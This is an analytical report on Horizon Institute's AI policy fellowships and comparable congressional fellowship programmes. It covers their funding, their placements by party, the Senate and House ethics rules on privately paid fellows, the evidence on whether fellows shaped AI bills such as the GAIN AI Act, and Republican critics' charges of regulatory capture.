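Grantable lists another large gift, $6.5 million in 2022 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which also manages donor-advised funds. The entry looks wrong, because the Good Ventures and Action Fund money already accounts for all of Horizon's revenue that year, and $6.5 million is more than Horizon took in during all of 2023. The foundation may have paid the money over several years, or the entry may be a mistake.

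Horizon says it takes no government or corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs' *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026). Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that it also turns down donors who seem to want particular policy outcomes. By the end of 2024 Horizon had $20 million in assets, nearly four times what it spent that year. These savings make it less dependent on any one donor's next donation, although they probably include a lot of Good Ventures' money.

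Horizon's early leaders came from the same circle as its funders. Its board in 2022 was Zwetsloot, his co-founder Joan Gass, and Helen Toner, who worked at CSET and was also on OpenAI's board. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, was once on Horizon's advisory board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

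### How many people has Horizon placed?

The Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and was preparing another 35 for 2026, its largest group so far, according to its January 2026 job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026). Horizon also wrote in the advertisement that it had helped over 100 experts through the fellowship, a figure that probably includes some of the new group.

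Horizon's other programmes reach many more people, but do not put them in government offices on its payroll. The Career Accelerator, a part-time online course with mentoring and career grants, had taken more than 60 participants since 2025. Horizon had also helped over 1,000 people through events, career advice and headhunting, and some of them found new jobs as a result. Using the figure of 1,000 for Horizon's fellows would overstate their number about twelvefold.

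In late 2025, the Washington Examiner counted 15 fellows who had worked in Congress, less than a fifth of the total of 80.

### How does TechCongress differ?

TechCongress places fellows only in Congress and has a broader set of known funders. It began in 2015 at New America, a Washington think tank, with money from the Ford Foundation and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, who later joined OpenAI's board. This account of its origins comes from *TechCongress Foundation*, a profile on the conservative research site InfluenceWatch.

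Like Horizon, TechCongress does not look for government experience. TechCongress' *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship* requires applicants to be US citizens or to qualify for the DACA programme, which protects some immigrants who arrived as children, while Horizon asks only that fellows be eligible to work in the United States. TechCongress has an early-career level, for people with about two to six years' experience, and a senior one.

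TechCongress's training is shorter than Horizon's, but it is full-time and in person. TechCongress reported that its fellows spent three weeks in Washington in January 2026 learning how a bill becomes law, how to write a memo and how to plan a hearing. They then met congressional staff at a launch event and interviewed with offices in February and March. Horizon's fellows joined them for the event and for a tour of Capitol Hill.

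TechCongress's *Apply to Our Fellowship Programs* gives the 2026 pay for senior fellows as $96,720 a year. Early-career fellows got $6,125 a month from January to October, or $61,250 in total. Horizon's standard salary for 2027 is about a third higher than TechCongress's senior rate for 2026.

Fellows do much the same work as regular staff. An advertisement posted by America's Future (2026) lists writing legislation, preparing hearings and building coalitions among their duties. TechCongress calls its fellowship "first and foremost" an educational experience. That description matters because the House exception for privately paid fellows covers programmes that mainly educate them.

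Much of TechCongress's money has come from large foundations that support many causes. The Knight Foundation, which mostly funds journalism and local communities, gave $1 million in 2018 and $2.25 million in 2022, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide's *TechCongress Congressional Innovation Fellowship* (2021). The 2018 grant was meant to help TechCongress grow from six fellows to 16 by 2020, according to the Knight Foundation's *TechCongress to promote better technology policy making and leadership in Congress*. The Packard Foundation's *TechCongress Foundation* records $450,000 in each of 2023 and 2026, and the Hewlett Foundation's *TechCongress* (2022) records $200,000. For comparison, TechCongress's 2024 budget was about $2.9 million, according to Impala's *TechCongress Foundation*. Its funders that year also included the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, so not all of its original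 donors are public.

Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists grants from Horizon of $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS. Some of Open Philanthropy's funding for Horizon may therefore have reached both programmes, though in small amounts compared with what Horizon received.

### How does the AAAS programme work?

AAAS, the scientific society that publishes the journal *Science*, has sent scientists to work in Congress as fellows since 1973. They come from every branch of science and engineering, and only some work on AI. Fellows must be US citizens and normally need a doctorate, though engineers can qualify with a master's degree and three years' experience.

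Most AAAS congressional fellows apply through a scientific society in their own field, such as the American Physical Society. The society selects them and pays for their year in Congress. AAAS trains them together in September, and they then interview with offices much as the other programmes' fellows do. AAAS also sends fellows to federal agencies, which generally pay for the fellows they host.

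Because many societies fund the AAAS programme, no single donor has the role in it that Open Philanthropy had in Horizon's early years. But Bordelon reported in December 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to fund a special group of AAAS fellows who worked on AI in Senate offices. Those companies had a more direct interest in AI legislation than most foundations do, and Horizon says it would not accept their money.

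### How many fellows work for each party?

The Washington Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The difference is too small to show that Horizon favours Republicans. If each of the 15 placements were equally likely to go to either party, a split at least this uneven would occur about 61 percent of the time. The newspaper did not list the offices or give dates, so the count may miss some placements.

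TechCongress has a policy of placing equal numbers with each party. The table shows its 2026 placements, from TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*.

| Host office | Party | Level | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senator Ron Wyden | Democratic | Senior | Privacy, cybersecurity, consumer protection |
| Senator Brian Schatz | Democratic | Early-career | AI governance, online safety, privacy |
| Senator Mark Warner | Democratic | Senior | AI and work, government performance |
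| Representative Doris Matsui | Democratic | Senior | Energy, environment, technology |
| Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | Democratic | Senior | AI regulation, data centres, automation, privacy |
| Representative Lori Trahan | Democratic | Early-career | Consumer protection, mainly privacy |
| House Oversight Committee, minority staff | Democratic | Early-career | Federal technology, AI, cybersecurity |
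| House Judiciary Committee, minority staff | Democratic | Early-career | AI, intellectual property, antitrust, surveillance |
| Senator Mike Rounds | Republican | Senior | AI, data, quantum computing, workforce |
| Senator Eric Schmitt | Republican | Early-career | AI and national security |
| Representative Julie Fedorchak | Republican | Early-career | AI and energy, data centres |
| Representative Matt Van Epps | Republican | Early-career | Science, space, cybersecurity, energy |
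| House Foreign Affairs Committee, majority staff | Republican | Early-career | Export controls, semiconductors |
| House Select Committee on China, majority staff | Republican | Senior | AI, semiconductors, quantum computing, robotics |
| House Appropriations Committee | Not stated | Senior | Committee modernisation |

Of the 15 placements, eight are with Democrats and six with Republicans. TechCongress does not assign the Appropriations fellow to a party, but if that fellow works for the Republican majority, the split is eight to seven. Sixteen fellows arrived in January, and it is not clear what happened to the fellow missing from this count.

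The table shows where the fellows go, so it is better evidence of balance than what TechCongress or InfluenceWatch says about the programme. TechCongress calls itself "fiercely nonpartisan" in an advertisement carried by Diversify Tech. InfluenceWatch objects that a former Democratic congressional staffer runs the programme and that left-of-centre groups helped to launch it. Both descriptions may be accurate.

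### What do the party counts leave out?

The two parties received equal numbers of fellows, but those working for Republicans had a better chance of affecting legislation because Republicans controlled both chambers in 2026. All eight Democratic placements were with members or staff in the minority. The early-career fellow on the Foreign Affairs Committee's majority staff may have had more influence on chip exports than a senior fellow working for a Democrat, because that committee handles export-control bills and the majority sets its agenda. The China committee can investigate and publicise a problem, but it cannot send a bill to the House floor.

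The split is slightly different among TechCongress's seven senior fellows, of whom four worked for Democrats, two for Republicans and one at the Appropriations Committee. Nine of the 15 fellows had AI in their published list of subjects, and none of those lists consisted only of general AI policy. The Examiner's totals for Horizon do not show how senior Horizon's fellows were or what they worked on.

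For Horizon, a bigger omission from the nine-to-six split is everyone placed outside Congress. The Examiner also found fellows at the Defense Department, the Commerce Department and the White House. Any who worked there before January 2025 served a Democratic administration, and any who arrived later served a Republican one. The split also leaves out fellows at think tanks, which took two-thirds of the 2022 group and whose staff often advise Congress.

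The counts also leave out fellows whom an office hires when their fellowship ends. They may stay for years and rise to far more senior jobs. Measuring each programme's reach fairly would require tracking its former fellows by office, rank and length of service, but none of the three publishes enough detail to do that.

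## Do the fellows create a conflict of interest or change legislation?

The complaint that privately paid fellows have a conflict of interest is stronger than the claim that they have changed legislation. A strict reading of the Senate's ethics manual would have kept some Horizon fellows from working on much of AI policy, and the House does not require its offices to disclose who pays their fellows. But no public evidence shows that a fellow altered a bill in any of three cases that critics have raised.

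The dispute became public in October 2023, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's Democratic majority leader, was working on AI legislation with Senators Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds and Todd Young, both Republicans. According to Fortune's summary of the investigation, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), Heinrich, Rounds and Young each had one of these fellows, as did Senator Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked for the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee.

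Lazzaro said Open Philanthropy wielded influence "covertly". That is an exaggeration, since Open Philanthropy published its fellowship grant and Horizon recruits openly. A voter would still have found it hard to learn which people in a particular office had privately funded salaries.

### Why does outside pay worry ethics campaigners?

Tim Stretton works for the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that has studied congressional fellowships since 2016. He told the Washington Examiner that the AI industry was inserting its staff into Congress, where they might write the laws for their own field. That description fits a fellow who has just left OpenAI better than it fits Horizon, because Horizon says it takes no corporate money.

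Stretton made a more careful case in his testimony to a House committee, published as *POGO Calls on Congress to Add Safeguards to Congressional Fellowship Programs*. He objected to fellows working on subjects in which their sponsors have an interest, because a sponsor might use a fellow to promote its views or to build relationships it could exploit later. He did not want to abolish fellowships, and he agreed that fellows bring useful knowledge to short-staffed offices. But he thought even the appearance of a conflict damaged public trust, so on his view a critic need not prove that a donor gave anyone instructions.

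POGO ran its own fellowship in 2018 and 2019, and Stretton offered it as a model. Its fellows agreed to avoid any issue that could benefit POGO, and POGO limited its contact with them to pay and administration. It also published each fellow's stipend and host office. Finalists had to disclose their affiliations with organisations, and some had to sell assets or stay out of certain work.

The rule about subjects would be hard for an AI fellowship to copy. Offices take Horizon's fellows for their knowledge of AI, which is also the subject Horizon's original funder cares about. Stretton replied to this kind of objection that the programmes exist to educate fellows, not to give offices free labour, and that Congress should pay for its own experts. This position is consistent, but following it would leave many members with less technical help until Congress pays for those experts.

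### What do the Senate's rules forbid?

The Senate has already accepted much of Stretton's argument on paper. The Senate Select Committee on Ethics' *Senate Ethics Manual* (2003) bars fellows funded mainly by one company, individual or industry from working on issues related to that funder's interests. In the manual's example, a foundation pays for a professor's fellowship, and the foundation's interests determine which issues the professor must avoid. This can rule out working for some committees altogether.

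Under the rule, when an umbrella body administers a fellowship, the ethics committee also considers every source of funding for the fellow's pay. For a Horizon fellow in 2023, the committee would have had to consider Open Philanthropy and its main funders.

It is less clear what the rule would have required, because the manual does not define a philanthropy's "interest". If the word means a financial interest, the main problem would have been Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic, and fellows might have had to avoid bills affecting the company. If it includes a foundation's policy goals, fellows should have stayed out of most work on AI safety. The manual's foundation example favours the broader reading, since foundations usually promote causes rather than sell products. But the committee judges each fellowship individually, and it has published no ruling on Horizon's that would settle the question.

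The supervising senator makes the first decision about what a fellow may do. In a guide for administrators, the Senate Select Committee on Ethics (2021) reminds offices that the senator also judges whether the programme mainly educates the fellow or mainly gets the office's work done. The senator who makes these decisions also benefits from the free help.

Senate Rule 41, printed in the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, requires a supervisor to report who pays a fellow and how much, if the fellow stays for more than four weeks. The supervisor files when the fellow arrives, at the end of each quarter and when the fellow leaves. The public can read the forms, but when Stretton testified, they were available only on paper at an office in the Capitol complex.

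Even a correctly completed form may not name the donor. POGO reported in *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* that it found no requirement for an intermediary programme to disclose where its money came from. A Horizon fellow's form could therefore name Horizon and leave out Open Philanthropy. This matters more for recent fellows, because the donors behind most of Horizon's 2024 revenue are anonymous. The ethics committee could ask Horizon privately who they were, but the public cannot check for conflicts of interest with unknown donors.

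Many offices also failed to file required forms. POGO compared the Senate's records with an AAAS directory of 230 Senate placements between 2008 and 2018. Only 30 percent of those fellows had both required forms on file, the supervisor's report and the fellow's agreement to follow the Senate's code of conduct. For American Political Science Association fellows, the figure was 26 percent of 89 placements. About 14 percent of 442 supervisors' reports filed between April 2016 and July 2018 did not name the source of the fellow's pay.

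These figures are a reason not to assume that the Senate was checking whether fellows followed the rules. They are not evidence that Horizon's fellows broke them, because the figures predate Horizon and cover fellows in every field.

### Are the House's rules weaker?

House fellows have a similar duty to avoid work that benefits their sponsor, but the House Ethics Committee gives a permissive example. A scientist paid by a pharmaceutical company may work for the Science Committee, as long as she avoids legislation that would directly benefit the company. She could presumably work on science policy that affected the whole industry. By the same reasoning, a Horizon fellow could work on any AI bill that didn't directly benefit Horizon or another organisation the fellow was affiliated with.

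Horizon's programme also fits the House's definition of a fellowship rather awkwardly. The manual describes a fellow as still receiving their usual pay from an employer, but Horizon's fellows often leave a job and are then paid a salary by Horizon. Another example in the manual allows an educational programme to pay a "visiting fellow" a stipend, so the arrangement is probably acceptable.

The House banned private support for official work in 1977. The House Ethics Committee wrote in a 1990 letter to members that the commission behind the ban had wanted a "wall" between public and private money. The ban's exception for educational fellowships is harder to defend when fellows do the same work as regular staff.

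The House does not address Stretton's objection about disclosure at all. When he testified, it kept no records of its fellows and did not require offices to report who paid them. Stretton asked the House to adopt the Senate's disclosure rules, put the forms online and stop former fellows from lobbying their host office for a year. These changes would not require anyone to decide whether AI safety counts as a donor's interest.

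### Does Horizon choose fellows for their beliefs?

Horizon denies using fellows to pursue policy goals. It told the Washington Examiner that it takes no policy positions, that its fellows and donors span the political spectrum, and that host offices decide what fellows work on. It also said it does not screen candidates for ideological alignment.

Members of Congress choose their fellows, supervise them and decide which bills to introduce, so a fellow would have little success pursuing an agenda the member did not want. This control does not remove the conflict of interest, however, because the Senate's rule restricts the subjects a fellow may work on, whoever assigns the work.

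Even if the denial of screening is accurate, the fellows may still share their funder's outlook. Given Horizon's origins at CSET and Open Philanthropy, people who already worry about AI catastrophe are probably more likely to hear of the programme and to think it worth a year or two of their careers. Horizon could judge every application fairly and still select a disproportionate number of these people.

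A person close to the institute told the Washington Examiner that fellows held a wide range of views on export controls and effective altruism. Some fellows have published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI or opposing heavy regulation. Fellows therefore did not have to pass a strict test of belief, but selection could still have favoured a general leaning. An anonymous survey asking applicants and fellows the same questions about AI risk would show whether selection made the group more uniform.

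### What would count as changing a bill?

A fellow's presence in an office is weak evidence of influence on legislation. Evidence that the fellow worked on the subject of a bill is stronger, and evidence that a particular clause came from the fellow is stronger still. POGO's older cases from energy policy show how much of this influence public records can establish.

Benjamin Reinke, a fellow on the Senate energy committee, received $60,000 from the American Nuclear Society during the year he worked on a 2016 energy bill. The society lobbied for a nuclear measure that senators later added to the bill. Reinke wrote that he had worked on the bill and several amendments, and the committee's chair thanked him on the Senate floor. POGO could therefore show that he worked on legislation his sponsor wanted, but not which sections he worked on.

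IEEE-USA, an engineers' group, sponsored Robert Bartolo's fellowship with Senator Bob Casey. In his final report to the group, Bartolo described trying to get parts of Casey's clean-vehicle bill into a larger highway bill. IEEE-USA had recommended similar measures, according to POGO's *The Insidious (and Totally Legal?) Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress*. Casey's office said it barred outside fellows from any issue that could conflict with their sponsor's interests, but it had not filed the required forms for Bartolo.

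The evidence in the three AI cases is thinner than in either of these.

| Case | Fellow in the office | Work on the subject | Effect on the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate AI forums, 2023 | With three of the four senators in charge | On AI or a related subject | None shown | A policy roadmap in May 2024 |
| Blumenthal-Hawley licensing framework, 2023 | With Blumenthal | Not known | None shown | Congress did not pass it |
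| GAIN AI Act, 2025 | With Senator Jim Banks, at least before his office drafted it | Office did not answer | None shown | Congress left it out of the final defence bill |

### The Senate forums and the licensing framework

Schumer and the three other senators held nine forums on AI between September and December 2023. Critics complained that he was taking advice from technology executives who stood to profit from the rules. Fellows could have suggested guests, written questions or summarised the discussions for their senators. These are ordinary tasks for congressional staff, and they can affect which arguments a senator hears. No public record shows which of these tasks the fellows performed.

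The forums and the senators' roadmap do not suggest that one group controlled the process. Only one of the nine forums was about "doomsday scenarios", while others covered jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. The roadmap called for at least $32 billion a year in non-defence spending on AI and left most rules to the committees. A fellow might have influenced a passage in the roadmap, but anyone claiming so would need to identify the passage.

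Blumenthal, who wrote the licensing framework with Josh Hawley, had a fellow from OpenAI, a company that supported licensing, but he could easily have got the idea without the fellow. Sam Altman recommended licensing at a public hearing that Blumenthal chaired in May 2023, and Jeff Alstott's licensing plan was also circulating in Congress that spring.

The fellow had come from OpenAI, but the Senate's rule on outside pay concerns a fellow's current funder, which OpenAI was not. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, whose co-founder Jack Clark opposed licensing, so the framework does not fit a simple story in which an investor paid for a fellow to deliver the policy his company wanted. Someone fresh from OpenAI may still have made its view of licensing seem more sensible to colleagues.

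One of the host offices on Politico's list is a case against the theory of capture. The House Science Committee had one of the fellows in October 2023, but its leaders wrote to NIST that December to criticise AI safety research and the apparent plan to fund RAND. Open Philanthropy, a RAND donor, would hardly have wanted that letter. The fellow may have had nothing to do with it, but hosting a fellow did not make the committee friendly to the funder's other projects.

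### Did a fellow shape the GAIN AI Act?

Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the GAIN AI Act in 2025. The bill would have given American buyers a right of first refusal on advanced AI chips when a chipmaker applied for a licence to export them to China or another US adversary, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Jim Banks’ AI Chip Legislation Opens Rift Between China Hawks, Industry Leaders* (2025). Many people in AI safety favour limits on chip exports to China, and so does Anthropic.

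The Washington Examiner reported that Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow. During the fellowship, his office worked with that of Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, on letters about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China. His office later drafted the GAIN AI Act, but it is not clear whether the fellow was still there. The office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill.

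The newspaper found better evidence elsewhere that fellows worked on export policy. Horizon's profile of a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee described her as "supporting export controls". Another fellow researched export controls at the Bureau of Industry and Security. Both then received offers to stay in government. These profiles show fellows working on a subject that matters to Horizon's original funder, but they don't connect either fellow to a change in a bill or rule.

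Banks's bill had powerful supporters and opponents with no connection to Horizon. Microsoft and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation supported it, while Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it, according to Nextgov's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025). Amazon also supported it. That September, Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reported that the White House's David Sacks had urged Senate Republicans to drop the bill.

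The Senate kept the measure in its version of the annual defence bill, which it passed by 77 votes to 20 in October 2025 (Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025)). The vote was on the whole defence bill, so it does not show that 77 senators wanted the chip rule. The House version did not include the measure, and in December negotiators left it out of the final text. It did not become law, whatever the fellow contributed to it. Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* described the omission as a major win for Nvidia.

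Some of its ideas may have survived. In July 2026 Banks said that the Trump administration had put the bill's core principles into a January rule on exports of Nvidia's H200 chip (Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026)). But he had a reason to claim credit, and the administration had lobbied against the earlier bill. He made the claim while announcing that the Senate's next defence bill included another of his proposals, the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would ban sales of the most advanced AI chips to China for 18 months.

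That proposal has advanced further. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by early December 2026, House and Senate leaders had agreed to include it in the final defence bill. If it passes, critics may cite it as a success for the fellowship, but any link would depend on undocumented work by a fellow on an earlier bill, followed by more than a year of decisions by members, lobbyists and the White House.

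### What does research on congressional staff show?

Although no case has been proven, the critics' worry has some basis, because research suggests that staff affect what members of Congress achieve. The most relevant study, *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives* (Montgomery and Nyhan, 2017), used employment records to follow House staff as they moved between members' offices. If staff take their skills and habits with them, members who have employed the same people should come to resemble each other.

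Members who exchanged staff between one Congress and the next had similar records of legislative effectiveness, roughly a measure of how far their bills get. Montgomery and Nyhan concluded that staff had substantial independent effects on members' productivity and policy preferences. But aides choose whom they work for, which may also explain the similarity. An aide who leaves one energetic conservative may look for another, and the two members would have been similar anyway. In the Arizona, Indiana and New Mexico houses, members who shared personal staff did not consistently vote more alike.

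A cleaner test came in 1995, when the House abolished legislative service organisations, groups through which members pooled money to hire shared staff. The groups' leaders lost staff but other members did not, so a researcher could compare how the two did afterwards. LegBranch's *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker* reports that the leaders became less effective. This is evidence that staff help members get bills through, but not that staff change what members want.

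In field experiments in a state legislature, the political scientist Adam Zelizer tested something closer to a fellow's daily work by arranging briefings on pending bills for some legislators and not others. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* explains that briefed legislators became more likely to cosponsor the bills, and that the information also influenced their office mates. Because Zelizer decided who got a briefing, the legislators' existing interests could not explain the difference.

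Together these studies make it plausible that a well-informed fellow could affect a member's choices. None of them covered privately paid fellows, who are often new to politics and may leave after a year. An experienced legislative director who moves between offices probably has much more influence.

### How could anyone separate influence from selection?

Offices that already care about AI have the most reason to want an AI fellow, and fellows who want to work on AI will apply to members who are active on it. Offices with fellows would therefore produce more AI bills than others even if the fellows contributed nothing.

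The senators' careers fit that explanation. Heinrich helped found the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, three years before Horizon's first group of fellows. Banks sponsored the Countering Communist China Act in 2021, while he was in the House. Neither man needed a fellow to interest him in the subject, although a fellow could have helped him turn a general interest into a specific proposal.

Horizon probably has the data for a better test. Most of its fellows receive more than one offer, so most turn down at least one office that wanted them. A researcher could compare the bills from those offices with the bills from offices that got the fellow, and check both groups' records from before the fellowship began. Fellows may prefer the offices with the best prospects of passing something, so the comparison would be imperfect, but it would still be much fairer than comparing hosts with the rest of Congress.

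TechCongress could provide another comparison because its known donors are more varied. If offices with Horizon fellows moved towards Open Philanthropy's priorities and similar offices with TechCongress fellows did not, that would suggest that Horizon's network had an effect beyond technical help.

The small number of fellows makes it very hard to measure whether they change legislation. If 60 percent of offices with a fellow introduced an AI bill, against 30 percent of similar offices without one, a study would need about 42 offices in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting even that large a difference. The Washington Examiner found only 15 Horizon placements in Congress, so researchers would have to combine several years or several programmes.

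For a single bill, documents would be more useful than statistics. Dated drafts, comments on them and the fellow's assignments could show whether a clause existed before the fellow joined the office and who proposed it. The Freedom of Information Act produced the records on Ben Buchanan's hiring, but it does not cover congressional offices, so these documents will usually become public only if a member or a fellow releases them.

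## Why do Republican critics call the ties a partisan project?

Republican critics join the grants, the government jobs and the later moves to AI companies into one argument. Different people have supplied different parts of it, but at its strongest it has four premises:

1. A donor with a financial stake in a frontier lab paid for the think tanks and fellowships where AI policy experts worked and trained.
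2. Some of those experts joined the Biden administration or advised it, and helped to write its AI rules.
3. The rules favoured established labs, including the donor's, by making it harder for other companies to compete.
4. The labs then hired some of the officials.

This argument could be true even if nobody gave orders or broke a law. The grants, the government jobs and the later hires are all real, though Elizabeth Kelly, one of Anthropic's most senior recruits, had worked on White House economic policy, not at one of the think tanks. The argument depends most on the claim that the rules favoured established labs, which is also the claim with the least evidence.

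The argument also combines a charge of partisanship with a charge of commercial favouritism, and either could be true without the other. A network of Democrats could write rules that cost AI companies a lot, and a company could win favourable rules with help from both parties. To support the charge of partisanship, critics would need to show that the staff and money went mainly to Democrats, or that the policies served aims only Democrats held. The commercial charge would require evidence that the rules cost competitors more than they cost the established labs, and ideally that those labs had asked for them.

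The commercial charge came first, in June 2023, when the investor Marc Andreessen published an essay warning that large AI companies would use regulation to form a cartel. He compared this to the banking reforms after the 2008 financial crisis, which in his view had left the biggest banks as dominant as before. According to Fortune (2023), he thought the purpose of burdensome rules was to stifle competition from startups and the public. Politico's reporting that October added names and grants, and Senator Cruz then combined that reporting with the commercial charge.

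### What did Cruz ask the agencies?

On 1 July 2024 Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the Commerce Department, the Transportation Department, the National Science Foundation and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). He asked how agencies had coped with the work the AI executive order gave them. In his letter to the FTC (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), Cruz reasoned that they could have done it only by hiring people, pausing other projects, giving existing staff more to do or borrowing staff from outside. Since they had hired so few, he suspected that borrowed staff had done much of the work.

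The reasoning is weak. Agencies can pause projects and add duties without hiring new staff, and Cruz didn't estimate how many hours the tasks took. By April 2024 agencies had announced finishing only the tasks due within 180 days. His press release, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, shortened this to "all required actions". Cruz also acknowledged in a footnote that the order only encouraged independent agencies such as the FTC to act. It gave them no deadlines, so the workload argument hardly applied to the FTC.

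His questions were better than his reasoning. He asked the FTC to list everyone working there through the IPA, through a similar exchange programme for scientists and educators, or as a temporary special government employee. For each person he wanted the title, office, duties and a copy of any written agreement. He also asked how many people the agency had hired for AI work since October 2023, how many existing staff had taken on such work, and roughly how much of their time it took. The government does not keep a count of IPA assignees, and full answers from every agency would have supplied much of one.

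Cruz had already written that large AI companies were "influencing the Biden administration's AI policy from the inside". He relied partly on a New York Post report from March 2024 that Moskovitz was paying the salaries of fellows at the NSC, the Defense Department and the Commerce Department. Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic would make that a reason for concern, but funding salaries is not the same as a company lending its own staff, which the IPA does not allow.

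The agencies had until 15 July to reply, and it is unclear whether any did. Cruz had complained in his letter that the FTC had not answered his staff's earlier questions. Axios' *Ted Cruz probes tech money funding Biden AI staff* said a Republican win in the Senate could turn the letters into a lengthy investigation. Republicans won that November, and in January 2025 Cruz became the committee's chairman and Trump's appointees took over the agencies. His party then controlled most of the records he had asked for, but the most detailed records to emerge so far, on Ben Buchanan's hiring, came from a newspaper's freedom of information request.

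### The request to investigate a British think tank

In November 2024 Cruz asked Attorney General Merrick Garland to investigate whether foreign organisations were breaking the Foreign Agents Registration Act. The act requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign government or organisation to register with the Justice Department. Cruz's main example was the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit that studies how governments should handle advanced AI.

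Cruz gave his reasons in *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, published by the Senate Commerce Committee. The Centre had commented on agency proposals, spoken at one of the Senate's AI forums and lobbied officials in Washington. That week it was holding a conference in San Francisco with the British government's AI Safety Institute. Cruz also believed it had helped shape NIST's draft guidance on the misuse of AI models, because the draft cited the Centre several times. He wrote that its American branch was a shell with a "virtual office".

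Most of this is ordinary think tank work, and much of it was public. A citation shows that NIST's staff had read the Centre's research, but not that it influenced their decisions. Cruz's legal argument also had a difficulty. He called the Centre a foreign "principal", but the law as he quoted it requires whoever acts for a principal to register. That might include the Centre's American branch or the staff who lobbied in Washington, but he would have had to show that it did.

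He also accused the Centre of focusing on "left-wing social policy", because it counts unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI. The San Francisco conference was about how companies should manage severe risks from frontier models, so unemployment and inequality were at most part of the Centre's work. Garland left office two months later, and it is unclear whether the Justice Department opened an inquiry. The request adds little to the argument about personnel because it concerned outside advice, not officials' careers.

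### What did Marc Andreessen hear at the White House?

Andreessen's account of his meetings with Biden officials is the only direct testimony that the administration wanted to protect a few AI companies from competition. He and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, went to Washington in May 2024 and met "very senior people in the White House", as he put it in an interview quoted by Mind Matters.

His story became more dramatic over the following months. On a podcast the two men recorded that July, one of them said the White House believed that startups would not matter and only a few companies would be able to "field big models", according to Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*. In November, Joe Rogan asked Andreessen on Rogan's podcast what one does after such a meeting. Andreessen answered, "You endorse Donald Trump", in a clip reproduced in Power Line's *Is it still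 a conspiracy theory if it's true* (2024).

In December he told the journalist Bari Weiss that officials had described AI as a game for "two or three big companies", which the government would shield from competition and control. He said startups were "not going to be allowed to exist". MRC Free Speech America, a conservative campaign group, later publicised the interview.

In Andreessen's July version, the officials seem to be predicting that only a few companies could afford the biggest models, a fairly common forecast in 2024. In his December version, they seem to be describing a plan for the government to keep everyone else out. Andreessen did not name the officials in these accounts, and no notes from the meetings are public. He may have reported their remarks accurately, or he may have heard a prediction as a threat. His firm invests in AI startups, so either would have given him reason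 to worry.

Sam Altman disputed the story on the same podcast soon afterwards. "I don't think it's true, I don't know what he's referencing," he told Weiss, according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. He said that OpenAI and other companies had met with the administration, but that nobody had proposed limiting AI to a few firms in return for obedience. Altman was describing different meetings, and he had a reason to deny such a plan because it would have protected his company. But he also questioned whether Biden's team was competent enough to carry it out.

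The administration's public decisions fit Altman's account better. The executive order required no licence to train a model. In July 2024 the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency also recommended against restricting models whose weights anyone can download, which many startups build on. Buchanan later described the policy's purpose differently from Andreessen, saying in *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, a March 2025 interview with Ezra Klein of the New York Times, that the team had been laying a foundation for more powerful AI that would arrive after it left office, for the sake of national security and economic strength. Someone in the White House may still have said what Andreessen remembers, but this evidence is hard to reconcile with it having been settled policy.

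### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic first of commercial self-interest and then of partisanship. In October 2025 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described AI in a post on X as a "real and mysterious creature". Sacks replied on 14 October that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). A couple of days later he said that the company had positioned itself as "a foe of the Trump administration" (Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash*).

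*White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) took the core of the claim to be that talk of AI safety was only a commercial tactic, and called this a convenient line for people who want faster development. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder, also defended Anthropic. His firm had invested in the company, so his support counts for little.

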